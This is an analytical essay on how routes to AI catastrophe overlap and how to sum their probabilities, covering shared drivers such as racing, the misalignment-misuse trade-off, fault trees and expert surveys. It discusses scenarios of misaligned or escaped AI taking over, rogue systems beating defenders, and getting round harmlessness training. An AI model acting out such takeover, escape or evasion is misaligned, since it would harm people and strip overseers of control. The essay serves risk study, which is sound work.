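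Another sceptical argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is already doing. This may be a good reason to spend time and money differently, but it isn't evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) mixes the two kinds of reason. It objects that people who expect AGI assume that technology inevitably progresses, which is a reason to doubt the danger. It also objects that their ideas suit Silicon Valley and attract too much money and too many powerful supporters, which could be true even if the danger were real. AlgorithmWatch gave these reasons together, so this isn't drift. It would be if the organisation later accepted that AGI was coming and relied on the second objection to dismiss the risk.

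Someone can give a different reason for optimism about each route without being evasive. In July 2026, for example, Barak had separate reasons for his relative optimism about cyberattacks, economic disruption and misalignment. If AI turned out to help attackers more than defenders, he should become more worried about cyberattacks, even though today's models behave well.

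## Do the routes rise and fall together?

Barak's reasons for optimism differ from route to route, but a single change could undermine several of them. If AI companies began struggling to stay in business, they might test their models less and guard them less carefully, which would make both misalignment and misuse more likely. Financial pressure like this is a *shared driver*, a condition that raises or lowers the likelihood of several routes together. Routes with a shared driver aren't independent, because learning that one has opened suggests that the driver is present and that the others may be open too.

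### What the routes have in common

At least four conditions plausibly feed every route. The table gives one way in which each does so:

| | Misalignment | Competition | Misuse | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More capable AI** | People find it harder to stop a system with bad goals | Rivals have more to fear from falling behind | Attackers need less skill | AI can replace people in more kinds of work |
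| **Races between firms or states** | Developers cut testing short | Each side suspects the other of preparing to strike | Developers neglect security, and models leak | Employers and governments automate to keep up |
| **Fast progress** | Researchers have less time to study each model | Diplomats have less time to reach agreements | New weapons arrive before defences | Laws fall further behind |
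| **Weak institutions** | Nobody can make a company hold a model back | Nobody can enforce an agreement | Police and courts can't stop plotters | Nobody protects citizens' influence |

Competition counts here as both a route, because it can itself cause a catastrophe such as a war, and a driver, because it puts pressure on everything else.

Capability is probably the most important of the four, though the routes don't all need the same amount of it. If AI stopped improving soon, a takeover would become much less likely, and most institutions would go on needing people. Misuse might remain a risk, because a model doesn't have to surpass people at everything to help somebody make a pathogen. Greater capability can also reduce a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of progress that makes cyberattacks more sophisticated but also improves the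 defenses against them. Its effect on war looks worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would make a surprise attack more tempting and force each side to take ambiguous warning signs more seriously.

Races can make the other routes more likely through a series of steps. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, and its model leaks to someone with malicious aims. In another, a research team under pressure mistakes general improvements in ability for improvements in safety, and so speeds up the arrival of models that nobody can control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing companies keep their research secret from rivals, and therefore from the public, who need to know about it to protect their own influence.

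Racing also does harm by speeding up progress. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaces it. Speed is partly independent of racing, because AI could accelerate AI research even if only one company were doing any.

Fast progress makes slow institutions look weaker. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Institutions can also fail for reasons unrelated to speed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society might keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organise them. Protections that look separate can then fail together, because they all rely on the same communications or the same officials. Soares's worry about human competence is a broader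 version of this concern.

### Evidence from 2026

Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make loss of control, misuse and economic disruption all more acute. He became convinced that spending on prevention wasn't enough, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

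The reactions are more informative than the essay, because they show how competitors treat a safety proposal. Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both judged the precaution by how it would affect their own country's position in the race. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the major companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems.

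In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want it to set the pace.

Competition between companies doesn't always weaken precautions. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei has long hoped for this kind of "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, so the promises are weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a more demanding precaution.

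In November Amodei gave another reason to expect misalignment and misuse to go together. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends heavily on what developers do. Their safeguards affect whether people can misuse a model, while their care in training it and willingness to hold it back affect whether they lose control of it. A careless developer is likely to do badly on both.

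### How much shared drivers lower the total

With four independent routes at 10% each, the chance that at least one opens is 34.4%. To see what a shared driver does to this figure, suppose that half of all possible worlds are safe and that each route has a 20% chance of opening in the other half. Each route still has a 10% chance on average, but the total becomes

$$0.5\times(1-0.8^4)\approx 29.5\%$$

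The table shows what happens as the danger becomes concentrated in fewer worlds:

| Share of worlds that are dangerous | Chance of each route in those worlds | Chance that at least one of four opens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 34.4% |
| Half | 20% | 29.5% |
| A quarter | 40% | 21.8% |
| A fifth | 50% | 18.75% |
| A tenth | 100% | 10% |

The total falls because open routes increasingly occur in the same worlds. In every row, four routes at 10% each give an average of 0.4 open routes per world. Worlds with at least one open route have about 1.2 on average if the routes are independent, and about 2.1 if only a fifth of worlds are dangerous. The extra routes don't add to the chance of catastrophe, because one is enough.

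The correlation has to be strong to lower the total by much. The middle column also gives the chance that a second route is open if one is known to be open. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% lowers the total by only about five points. The chance would have to rise to about 56% to halve the total.

Most real drivers would probably have a smaller effect than this, because no world is perfectly safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and that each route has a 15% chance with a race and a 5% chance without one. Although a race triples the risk from every route, the total risk is 33.2%, only about one percentage point below the figure for independent routes. Learning that one route is open raises the chance of another only from 10% to 12.5%.

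The race still matters a great deal, since the total is 47.8% with one and 18.5% without. The average of the two, 33.2%, applies only if we don't know whether developers are racing. Once we know they are, we should use 47.8%, and the race is no longer a reason to treat the routes as correlated. After the events of September 2026, it's hard to doubt that there is a race of some kind, so anyone estimating the risk now should include it in the probability of each route. The remaining correlation has to come from things that are still uncertain, such as how capable AI will become and whether institutions will adapt in time.

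### When closing one route opens another

Some conditions make one route more likely and another less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility briefly in their paper on racing, but an earlier paper, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2025), examines it at length. It starts with an apparent dilemma between an AI with its own goals, which might take over, and an obedient one, which might help someone else take over.

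They conclude that this is a trade-off, but that developers could in principle escape it. An AI could serve the interests of everyone it might affect, so that no group could use it against another. It could also be aligned enough not to seize power itself, but not enough to help anyone else do so. One AI could also pose both dangers, since a partly aligned AI might obey long enough to help with one devastating attack and still turn on people later.

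Alignment can also be static or dynamic. An AI with *static* alignment shares its owner's present goals, while one with *dynamic* alignment adjusts as those goals change. Dynamic alignment avoids the misalignment that static alignment can develop over time, but it would also suit a would-be dictator whose plans keep changing.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off is plausible because many current techniques make AI easier to steer in any direction. Companies train models on feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including people with terrible aims. Harmlessness training is supposed to prevent misuse, but people can get around it with carefully worded requests or, as Esvelt's work showed, with cheap further training. Representation engineering, one of the techniques that Dung and Mai compared, can make a model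 less honest as well as more honest. An AI that lets people correct it, one of the two ways of succeeding that Yudkowsky considered, would also let a thief alter it.

The strength of the trade-off probably depends on the kind of misuse, with solving alignment raising the risk of a coup by more than the risk of a terrorist attack. Someone who wants to make a pathogen mainly needs accurate answers, which companies will train their models to give anyway because customers pay for them. Further progress on alignment might add little to that danger. A coup needs AI that stays loyal throughout a long, complicated operation, which is much closer to what alignment researchers are trying to build.

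By contrast, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect most social measures, including slower races, independent assessments before release and clear legal liability, to reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, or at least to reduce one without increasing the other. So whether the two risks rise together depends on what we are uncertain about. They should be negatively correlated if we are mainly uncertain whether researchers will solve alignment, and positively correlated if we are mainly uncertain whether governments will restrain the race.

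### Why negative correlation brings the total closer to the sum

Suppose there is an even chance that researchers solve alignment. If they do, misuse has an 18% chance of ending in catastrophe and misalignment has a 2% chance. If they don't, these figures are reversed. Each route has a 10% chance on average, and the chance that at least one opens is

$$1-(0.82\times0.98)\approx 19.6\%$$

This lies between the 19% for independent routes and the plain sum of 20%. The sum double-counts futures in which both routes open, which have only a 0.36% chance here, compared with 1% if the routes are independent.

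Negative correlation can't raise the total risk by much when each route is unlikely. Four routes at 10% each give about a 34% chance of catastrophe if they are independent and 40% if they are mutually exclusive. Correlation matters much more when each route is likely. Two independent routes at 50% each give a 75% chance of catastrophe, but if one happens exactly when the other doesn't, catastrophe is certain. This would be the strict dilemma that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject.

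### Control and distribution

Decisions about who can use AI involve a similar trade-off. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak contrasts control with distribution. Control includes restricting the best models to governments and trusted users, and keeping AI research secret. Distribution includes giving the public strong models and being open about how governments and laboratories use them. Control makes it harder for terrorists to get help, but it leaves the strongest AI with a few people, who might use it to dominate everyone else. Distribution reduces that risk but makes it easier for terrorists to get help.

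Both of these dangers belong to the misuse route, so much of the trade-off is within it. A single probability for misuse may already account for this, but anyone who lists terrorism and seizure of power separately should expect them to be negatively correlated.

Restricting access could also make misalignment more dangerous. Barak argues that if only security agencies and laboratories had the best models, they would use them for the most sensitive work, including building the next generation of AI. Failures there are more likely to go unnoticed than failures in front of millions of users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that publishing a model's weights helps independent safety researchers who have little money. They leave the overall effect uncertain, because publishing the weights also makes it harder to ensure that the people who run the model keep it aligned.

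Barak thinks monitoring could weaken the trade-off. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but not if the attempt might expose the whole operation. Companies could then offer wide access and still deter some attackers. This wouldn't work for open-weight models. Barak works at OpenAI, which profits from wide access, although he says his opinions are his own.

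### Measuring the dependence

Nobody has reliable numbers for these correlations. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes two ways to state them clearly, though neither supplies the numbers. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows link events, such as "AI is misaligned" and "safeguards fail", and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. Anyone who draws one has to say how much a race would raise the chance of each route, so others can dispute the number. A *copula* is a function that separates the probability of each risk from how the risks depend on one another. An analyst could use one to keep every route at 10% and vary only the dependence between them, much as the table of dangerous worlds does.

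Researchers could look for the sign of some correlations in ordinary data:

| Question | What to compare | Sign of a positive correlation | Sign of a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does racing raise several risks together? | Safety testing and security at companies with and without close rivals | Companies with close rivals do worse on both | They do worse on one and better on the other |
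| Does alignment make misuse easier? | A model before and after alignment training, with its refusals removed both times | It misbehaves less and helps attackers less | It misbehaves less but helps attackers more |
| Does restricting access concentrate power? | AI-assisted attacks, and the gap between the best public and private models | Attacks increase as the gap widens | Attacks decrease as the gap widens |

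The size of a correlation is harder to find, but a rough estimate of how many times more likely one route becomes once another has opened would be enough. If that factor is about two for every pair of routes, treating them as independent causes little error, but if it is about five, the total risk is closer to half of what independence suggests.

Forecasters could estimate how likely misuse would be if researchers solved alignment and how likely it would be if they failed. Dung and Mai recommend that anyone analysing how a safety method might fail also consider which other methods share the weakness, and people who describe routes could likewise note which other routes share the same causes. Existing catalogues don't show how often the causes of AI risks occur together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many of more than 1,600 documented AI risks fit no single category, but this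 shows only that people often describe risks with mixed causes.

Data on small incidents could also mislead. A regulator that looks harder will find more security breaches and more misbehaving models, so the two could appear to rise together when only the inspections have increased. Failures may also be linked differently in a disaster. Two safeguards might fail separately in a hundred minor incidents and still fail together in a blackout, because both need electricity.

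## How to add the routes without counting twice

Without reliable figures for how the routes depend on one another, nobody can calculate the exact chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. But an estimate for each route is enough to set upper and lower limits on the total, and more careful questions can narrow that range. The main mistake to avoid is *double counting*, which means counting the same possible future under two routes and adding its probability twice.

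### The highest and lowest possible totals

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Misalignment is open in 10 of them and misuse in 10. If both are open in the same 4 futures, adding 10 and 10 counts those 4 twice, so the number with at least one open route is 10 + 10 − 4 = 16. For any two events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The correction gets longer with more routes. A future in which three routes are open appears three times in the sum, and subtracting the overlap between each pair removes it three times, so it has to go back in once. For four independent routes at 10% each, the calculation is

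$$40\% - 6\times1\% + 4\times0.1\% - 0.01\% = 34.39\%$$

This matches the answer from multiplying the chances that each route stays shut. Without independence, the calculation needs eleven separate overlaps, and nobody knows them. However, two limits hold whatever the overlaps are:

$$\text{largest single probability} \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \text{sum of the probabilities}$$

The total equals the lower limit if the other routes are open only in futures where the likeliest one is open too, and the upper limit if no two routes are ever open together. So the total for four routes at 10% each can be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

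The total probability of catastrophe is at least that of the likeliest route and at most the sum of all the routes, capped at 100%. Overlap between routes therefore matters more when the other routes have a high combined probability. If someone puts misalignment at 30% and the other three routes at 2% each, the total must be between 30% and 36%. With all four at 50%, it could be anything from 50% to 100%.

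### Taking the routes one at a time

A safer method is to estimate each route only for the futures that the earlier ones leave over:

1. Put the routes in any order and estimate the chance of a catastrophe by the one at the top.
2. Set aside the futures in which that happens, and estimate the next route's chance among the rest.
3. Carry on to the end of the list, then add up the futures set aside.

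With invented numbers, this might give:

| Route | Futures left, out of 100 | Chance of catastrophe in those futures | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 100 | 10% | 10.0 |
| Misuse | 90 | 11% | 9.9 |
| Competition | 80.1 | 8% | 6.4 |
| Gradual erosion | 73.7 | 9% | 6.6 |
| **Total** | | | **32.9** |

This method works even if the routes aren't independent, because each estimate covers only futures not already counted. But the estimates are harder to make. To say how likely misuse is if misalignment doesn't cause a catastrophe, one has to think about why it didn't. Perhaps AI progress stalled, which would make misuse less likely too. Or perhaps researchers solved alignment, and AI now obeys criminals as reliably as it obeys anyone else. The 11% in the table could be the average over 30 futures in which progress stalls and misuse has a 1% chance, and 60 in which alignment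 succeeds and misuse has a 16% chance.

The order of the list doesn't change the correct total, but it changes how much each route seems to contribute. If two routes are each open in 20% of futures, and both are open in 8%, whichever comes first adds 20 percentage points and the other adds 12. So a route's contribution may look small only because it came late in the list.

Reversing the order is also a good way to check someone's estimates. Suppose a forecaster puts misalignment at 20%, and misuse at 15% if misalignment causes no catastrophe, for a total of 32%. In the reverse order, the same forecaster puts misuse at 10%, and misalignment at 20% if misuse causes no catastrophe, for a total of 28%. The two totals should match, so at least one of the four estimates must be wrong.

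### One future under two labels

Carlsmith's scenario of many competing misaligned systems fits under both misalignment and competition. Suppose a forecaster gives misalignment 12% and competition 8%, with 3 points of each coming from this scenario. The sum is 20%, but the right total is 17%, because the sum counts the scenario twice. An attempted coup that turns into an AI takeover might appear under misuse, misalignment and a separate heading for hybrids, so a 1% chance of it would add 3 points instead of 1.

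Forecasters can avoid counting twice by deciding in advance which route each kind of future belongs to. They could assign a catastrophe to whatever started it, or to whatever finally took control from humanity. Either rule gives the right total if they follow it consistently, but the figure for each route will differ. In the example, competition gets either 8% or 5%, depending on where the shared 3 points go, so two people with the same view of the future could give different estimates of the risk from competition.

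### Estimates that leave out their conditions

Suppose a specialist in misalignment estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a specialist in misuse estimates 20% but assumes that AI does what people tell it to. The 20% applies only to the 70% of futures in which misalignment causes no catastrophe, so it adds 14 percentage points. The total is therefore 44%, rather than the two estimates' sum of 50%. If the 20% had been an estimate for all futures, the total could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

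A bare percentage can hide several such conditions. Suppose four specialists, one for each route, all say "10%":

| What each specialist means by 10% | Total |
|---|---|
| The chance over all futures, where the same futures are dangerous for every route | 10% |
| The chance if none of the other three routes causes a catastrophe, where only one of the four can happen | 30.8% |
| The chance if none of the routes earlier on the list causes a catastrophe | 34.4% |
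| The chance over all futures, where only one of the four can happen | 40% |

The 30.8% arises if each specialist ignores futures in which one of the other three routes leads to catastrophe. For every 9 futures without a catastrophe, there is then 1 for each of the four routes, which makes 4 catastrophes in every 13 futures. Ignoring the other routes is probably an easy mistake, since people who study one danger naturally imagine a world without the others.

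Published figures have the same problem. Many people in AI quote a *p(doom)*, their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of a superintelligence, including over 95% from Yudkowsky, 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Amodei. But Amodei's figure combines the risk of something going wrong with the AI itself and the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations and states. Anyone who took it for a misalignment estimate and added 10% for misuse would count misuse twice. He was also estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, not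 the chance of extinction.

### Routes that compete to come first

If one route leads to existential catastrophe, the others no longer can. Medical statisticians face the same problem, since somebody who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 80. Better treatment for heart disease can therefore raise the number of cancer deaths even if cancer is no more dangerous than before.

The calculation is easiest when the order of the risks is known. Suppose that misuse could cause a catastrophe only in the 2030s, with a 20% chance, and misalignment only in the 2040s, with a 50% chance if humanity gets that far. Adding the two gives 70%, which is too high because humanity reaches the 2040s in only 80% of futures. Misalignment therefore causes a catastrophe in 40% of futures, and the total risk is 60%.

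Usually nobody knows the order. Suppose that by 2100 misalignment would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were the only danger, and misuse a 40% chance. If the two are independent and each danger stays constant over the century, the results are:

| | Chance if it were the only danger | Chance that it happens first |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 40.3% |
| Misuse | 40% | 29.7% |
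| Sum | 90% | 70% |

The last column sums to the correct total. Someone who says misuse has a 40% chance and someone who says 29.7% may hold the same view, and adding one person's 50% to the other's 29.7% would give a meaningless figure.

This applies only to permanent catastrophes. If the threshold were 100 million deaths, a misuse disaster would leave survivors who still faced the risk of misalignment. The chance of at least one disaster would still be 70% if the first didn't change the chance of a second, and the 90% would correspond to an average of 0.9 disasters by 2100.

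### Gates in a fault tree

To draw a fault tree, people must write down how the causes of a disaster fit together, but they still have to add up the routes themselves. Barrett and Baum's tree joins six conditions with AND gates and branches into alternatives below them. For example, they list five reasons why a human attempt to give an AI safe goals might fail: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, somebody implements it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. They repeat these reasons for three approaches to safety, both before and during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 entries.

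The inputs to an OR gate can be correlated, and more than one can happen together. For example, one mistaken theory could ruin an approach both before and during self-improvement, so adding the probabilities of those two entries would count the same mistake twice.

Confusing "and" with "or" can distort an estimate more than getting a probability wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence restates this with an "and". If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with "or" and 25% with "and". The "and" version makes more sense, because people could still contain the superintelligence after the limits on self-improvement had failed.

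In other places Barrett and Baum leave the question open on purpose, with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". They don't know whether safe goals would require precautions both before and during self-improvement, or whether either set would be enough. Suppose the earlier precautions have a 30% chance of failing and the later ones 40%, independently. If either set is enough, both must fail, which has a 12% chance. If safe goals require both, the chance of failure is 58%. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. If the two versions are equally likely, the overall chance of failure is 35%, though neither version gives a figure close to that.

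Even if finished, their tree would give the probability of only one kind of misalignment catastrophe, in which a self-improving AI takes over. Other routes would need their own trees under another OR gate, and combining them would still require a separate estimate of how much the routes overlap.

### Outcomes with and without a disaster first

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid one kind of overlap by dividing existential outcomes according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe comes first. Permanent disempowerment, for example, might happen without one. Write $C$ for such a catastrophe, $E$ for an existential outcome, and $Q$ for the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once $C$ has happened. Then

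$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

The two terms can't overlap, because a future either contains such a catastrophe or doesn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, a 70% chance of avoiding an existential outcome after one, and a 5% chance that an existential outcome happens without one. The total existential risk is 20% × 30% + 5% = 11%. Adding the 20% and the 5% would give 25%, but most of that would be catastrophes from which humanity recovers.

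The formula also helps explain a confusing effect they point out. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, mostly by preventing recoverable ones, so the chance of an existential one falls only from 6% to 5%. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe then drops from 70% to 50%. The world looks more fragile, although the total risk has fallen from 11% to 10%.

This divides outcomes rather than causes, so misuse and competition could still overlap inside the first term by contributing to the same catastrophe. The three existential outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki consider, extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, can also overlap. If a catastrophe had a 10%, 15% and 20% chance of leading to them, the chance of avoiding all three would be between 55% and 80%. Multiplying the three chances of avoidance gives 61.2%, which is right only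 if the outcomes are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against combining estimates that cover different periods, so a 10% chance of misuse by 2050 can't simply be added to a 10% chance that misalignment ever causes a catastrophe.

### Estimating from both ends

Any list of routes to catastrophe probably leaves some out, and so does any list of ways to survive. Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* proposes using both kinds of list. He calls the routes "destruction stories" and adds up their probabilities, taking each one given that the earlier ones did not happen. This condition is essential because a plain sum can be higher than the true total. The result is a lower bound because there may be routes nobody has thought of.

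For an upper bound, he uses the four layers of protection that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call *survival stories*. They estimate the chance that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these chances. With invented chances of 80%, 90%, 75% and 85%, the chance that all four fail is 45.9%. The true risk could be lower, because humanity might survive in some way that isn't on the list.

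The list of routes gives a lower bound of 32.9%, and the survival stories give an upper bound of 45.9%. If the survival stories had given 25% instead, the upper bound would be below the lower one, and at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. Dung suggests using such contradictions to test the estimates.

For example, he says the original list poorly covers a scenario in which humanity survives because many superhuman AIs with different goals prevent one another from taking control. He argues that adding an "everything else" entry wouldn't help because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have never considered. That is a little too strong, since people could make a very rough estimate from how often earlier lists missed something.

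Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and are willing to add a fifth story about many AIs. If that story had a 20% chance of saving humanity when the other four had failed, their 45.9% estimate would fall to 36.7%. But they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. The comparison is weak because we know from experience why people miss parties, and we have no similar experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

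Both bounds also depend on their inputs. A lower bound built from exaggerated estimates can easily be too high, and the upper bound covers only the dangers that its survival stories would prevent. One of those stories is that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, yet Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race without either building such a system. If AI stalls in 20% of futures, and a war like this ends humanity's prospects in 5% of those, the upper bound should rise by one percentage point. The upper bound therefore applies to destruction by powerful AI, but not quite to all four routes.

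### What researchers have estimated

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) avoided much of the double counting by asking about shares instead of separate probabilities. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked each one to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

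- a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically;
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence for good;
- AI makes a war between humans worse or more likely;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI;
- something else happens.

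The definitions kept some of the scenarios from overlapping. Misuse, for instance, excluded weapons used in a war that would not have happened without AI. The answers are shares of all AI catastrophes, so a researcher who gave misuse 12% and thought the overall risk was 20% would put the risk from misuse at 2.4%.

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". Individual researchers spread their shares much less evenly, and 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

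Adding medians like these doesn't give the median total. For the three scenarios in which misaligned AI is to blame, the medians add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of the researchers' totals was 50%. Suppose three researchers each give 50% to a different one of the three scenarios and nothing to the other two. The median for each scenario is zero, though every researcher's total is 50%.

The survey also contains a likely example of routes competing to come first. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggest this may be because respondents came to think other scenarios would happen sooner, rather than because they doubted the argument for it.

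They acknowledge that the scenarios were not entirely mutually exclusive. A reader also noticed that their definition of an AI catastrophe seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI, built in time, would have prevented. The answers are also six years old.

More recent surveys have mostly asked about other things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, noted the lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, but he asked his 111 AI experts about their general beliefs. He found two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, so an average across all the experts may not reflect the views of either camp. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers worried most about out-of-control AI, against 11% for malicious use and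 10% for misuse. But the danger a researcher worries about most may not be the one they think most likely to end in catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the closest thing to a new set of probabilities. It is a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over three rounds in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as they were. Those 18 figures alone add up to at least 180%.

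The categories overlap heavily. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for centralised power, 16.6% for competition that leads companies to release error-prone systems, and 12.8% for false information. If a company rushed out a faulty model and criminals used it for a very expensive cyberattack, the disaster would count under both cyberattacks and competition. The total could be anywhere from 21%, if the other three categories fall entirely within the largest, to 68.4%, if none overlap.

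The threshold is also far below existential catastrophe, since the study's examples of catastrophic harm are over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Several disasters of that size could happen within five years, and if the percentages are averages over the experts, their sum is the average number of categories in which one would occur. A sum of 180% would then mean 1.8 of the 18 categories. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that all 24 risks stayed above 5% even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, which would add up to at least 1.2 categories. Neither number is the chance of at least one disaster, or shows how often such a disaster would become permanent.

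## Is one misaligned system among many enough?

The risk from misalignment depends heavily on how many AI systems have to go wrong before humanity loses control. The argument that small risks add up over many systems assumes that one is enough. If 100 systems each have a 1% chance of turning on people, the chance that at least one does is 63.4%, but that is the chance of a catastrophe only if the others can't stop it.

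One of Soares's readers made a similar complaint about his argument, which assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat everyone else. The outcome depends on how hard it is to defend compared with attacking, and on whether the other systems are any more trustworthy than the rogue one.

### Why one might be enough

Scholars of war call the relative difficulty of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes it as a comparison of how much each side must invest to win. Suppose that 99 trustworthy AI systems face one rogue, and all 100 have equal resources. The 99 can win if stopping one unit of attack takes 50 units of defence, but they lose if it takes 100.

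Biology may be a contest of the second kind, because an attacker has to release only one pathogen while defenders have to protect everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. It adds that defensive tools can also help attackers. For example, criminals can use software that finds security flaws to break into systems before companies fix them.

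An attacker can also choose its target. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* asks whether AI that obeys its owners could protect the world from AI powerful enough to take over. It points out that if an attacker can win in one area, and that is enough for a takeover, good defences elsewhere don't help. If there were five such areas and defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each, they would hold all five only 77% of the time.

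Obedient AI also has owners who must obey the law. A security company could protect its clients' computers, but it couldn't legally break into anyone else's to chase a rogue AI. An AI police force could act only after a crime and only in its own country, so it couldn't stop a system that gained control by manipulating people without breaking any law. A rogue AI could hack into data centres and pay people with stolen money. Defenders would have some advantages, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but this would make it easier for whoever controlled that AI to seize power.

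Cost and caution slow defenders down as well, while an attacker can fail many times and still succeed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that predictions about the balance between attack and defence assume companies will pay for defence. Organisations such as hospitals take a long time to install security updates and must keep their services running meanwhile.

### Why a rogue system might fail

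But an attack usually takes several steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that each step gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. If an attack takes six steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing it at each one, it goes unnoticed only 26% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance that at least one goes unnoticed to 95%, but if defenders caught a rogue AI on its first attempt, it might not get another.

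AI can also find flaws before attackers do. In a contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61% of the total. An attacker would still need only one of the 39% left unrepaired.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend systems in live hacking contests. Attackers broke in at about the same rate as defenders blocked them and kept services running, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against attackers having a large built-in advantage. It is weaker evidence about a hospital with no security staff, because both sides in the contests were equally prepared.

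Barak is optimistic about cybersecurity partly because costs are falling. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and even a small charity could have AI systems monitoring its network all night. Attackers may benefit first, since they may adopt new tools faster. He is less sure about biology, but points out that a biological attacker also needs materials and has to make and spread the pathogen undetected. Governments could make this harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

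His most general argument is about *compute*, the computing power that AI runs on. A much more intelligent attacker or defender can predict its opponent's strategy and use strategies that the opponent doesn't know exist. If intelligence increases with compute, and good actors have far more compute than bad ones and use it wisely, defenders could gain the advantage in many areas that now favour attackers.

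This argument works best against outsiders, such as terrorists with a stolen model or an AI that has escaped onto rented computers. A company with half the world's compute would have an enormous advantage over an escaped copy of a rival's model. The argument doesn't help if the company's own model is misaligned, because the misaligned AI would then have the advantage in compute.

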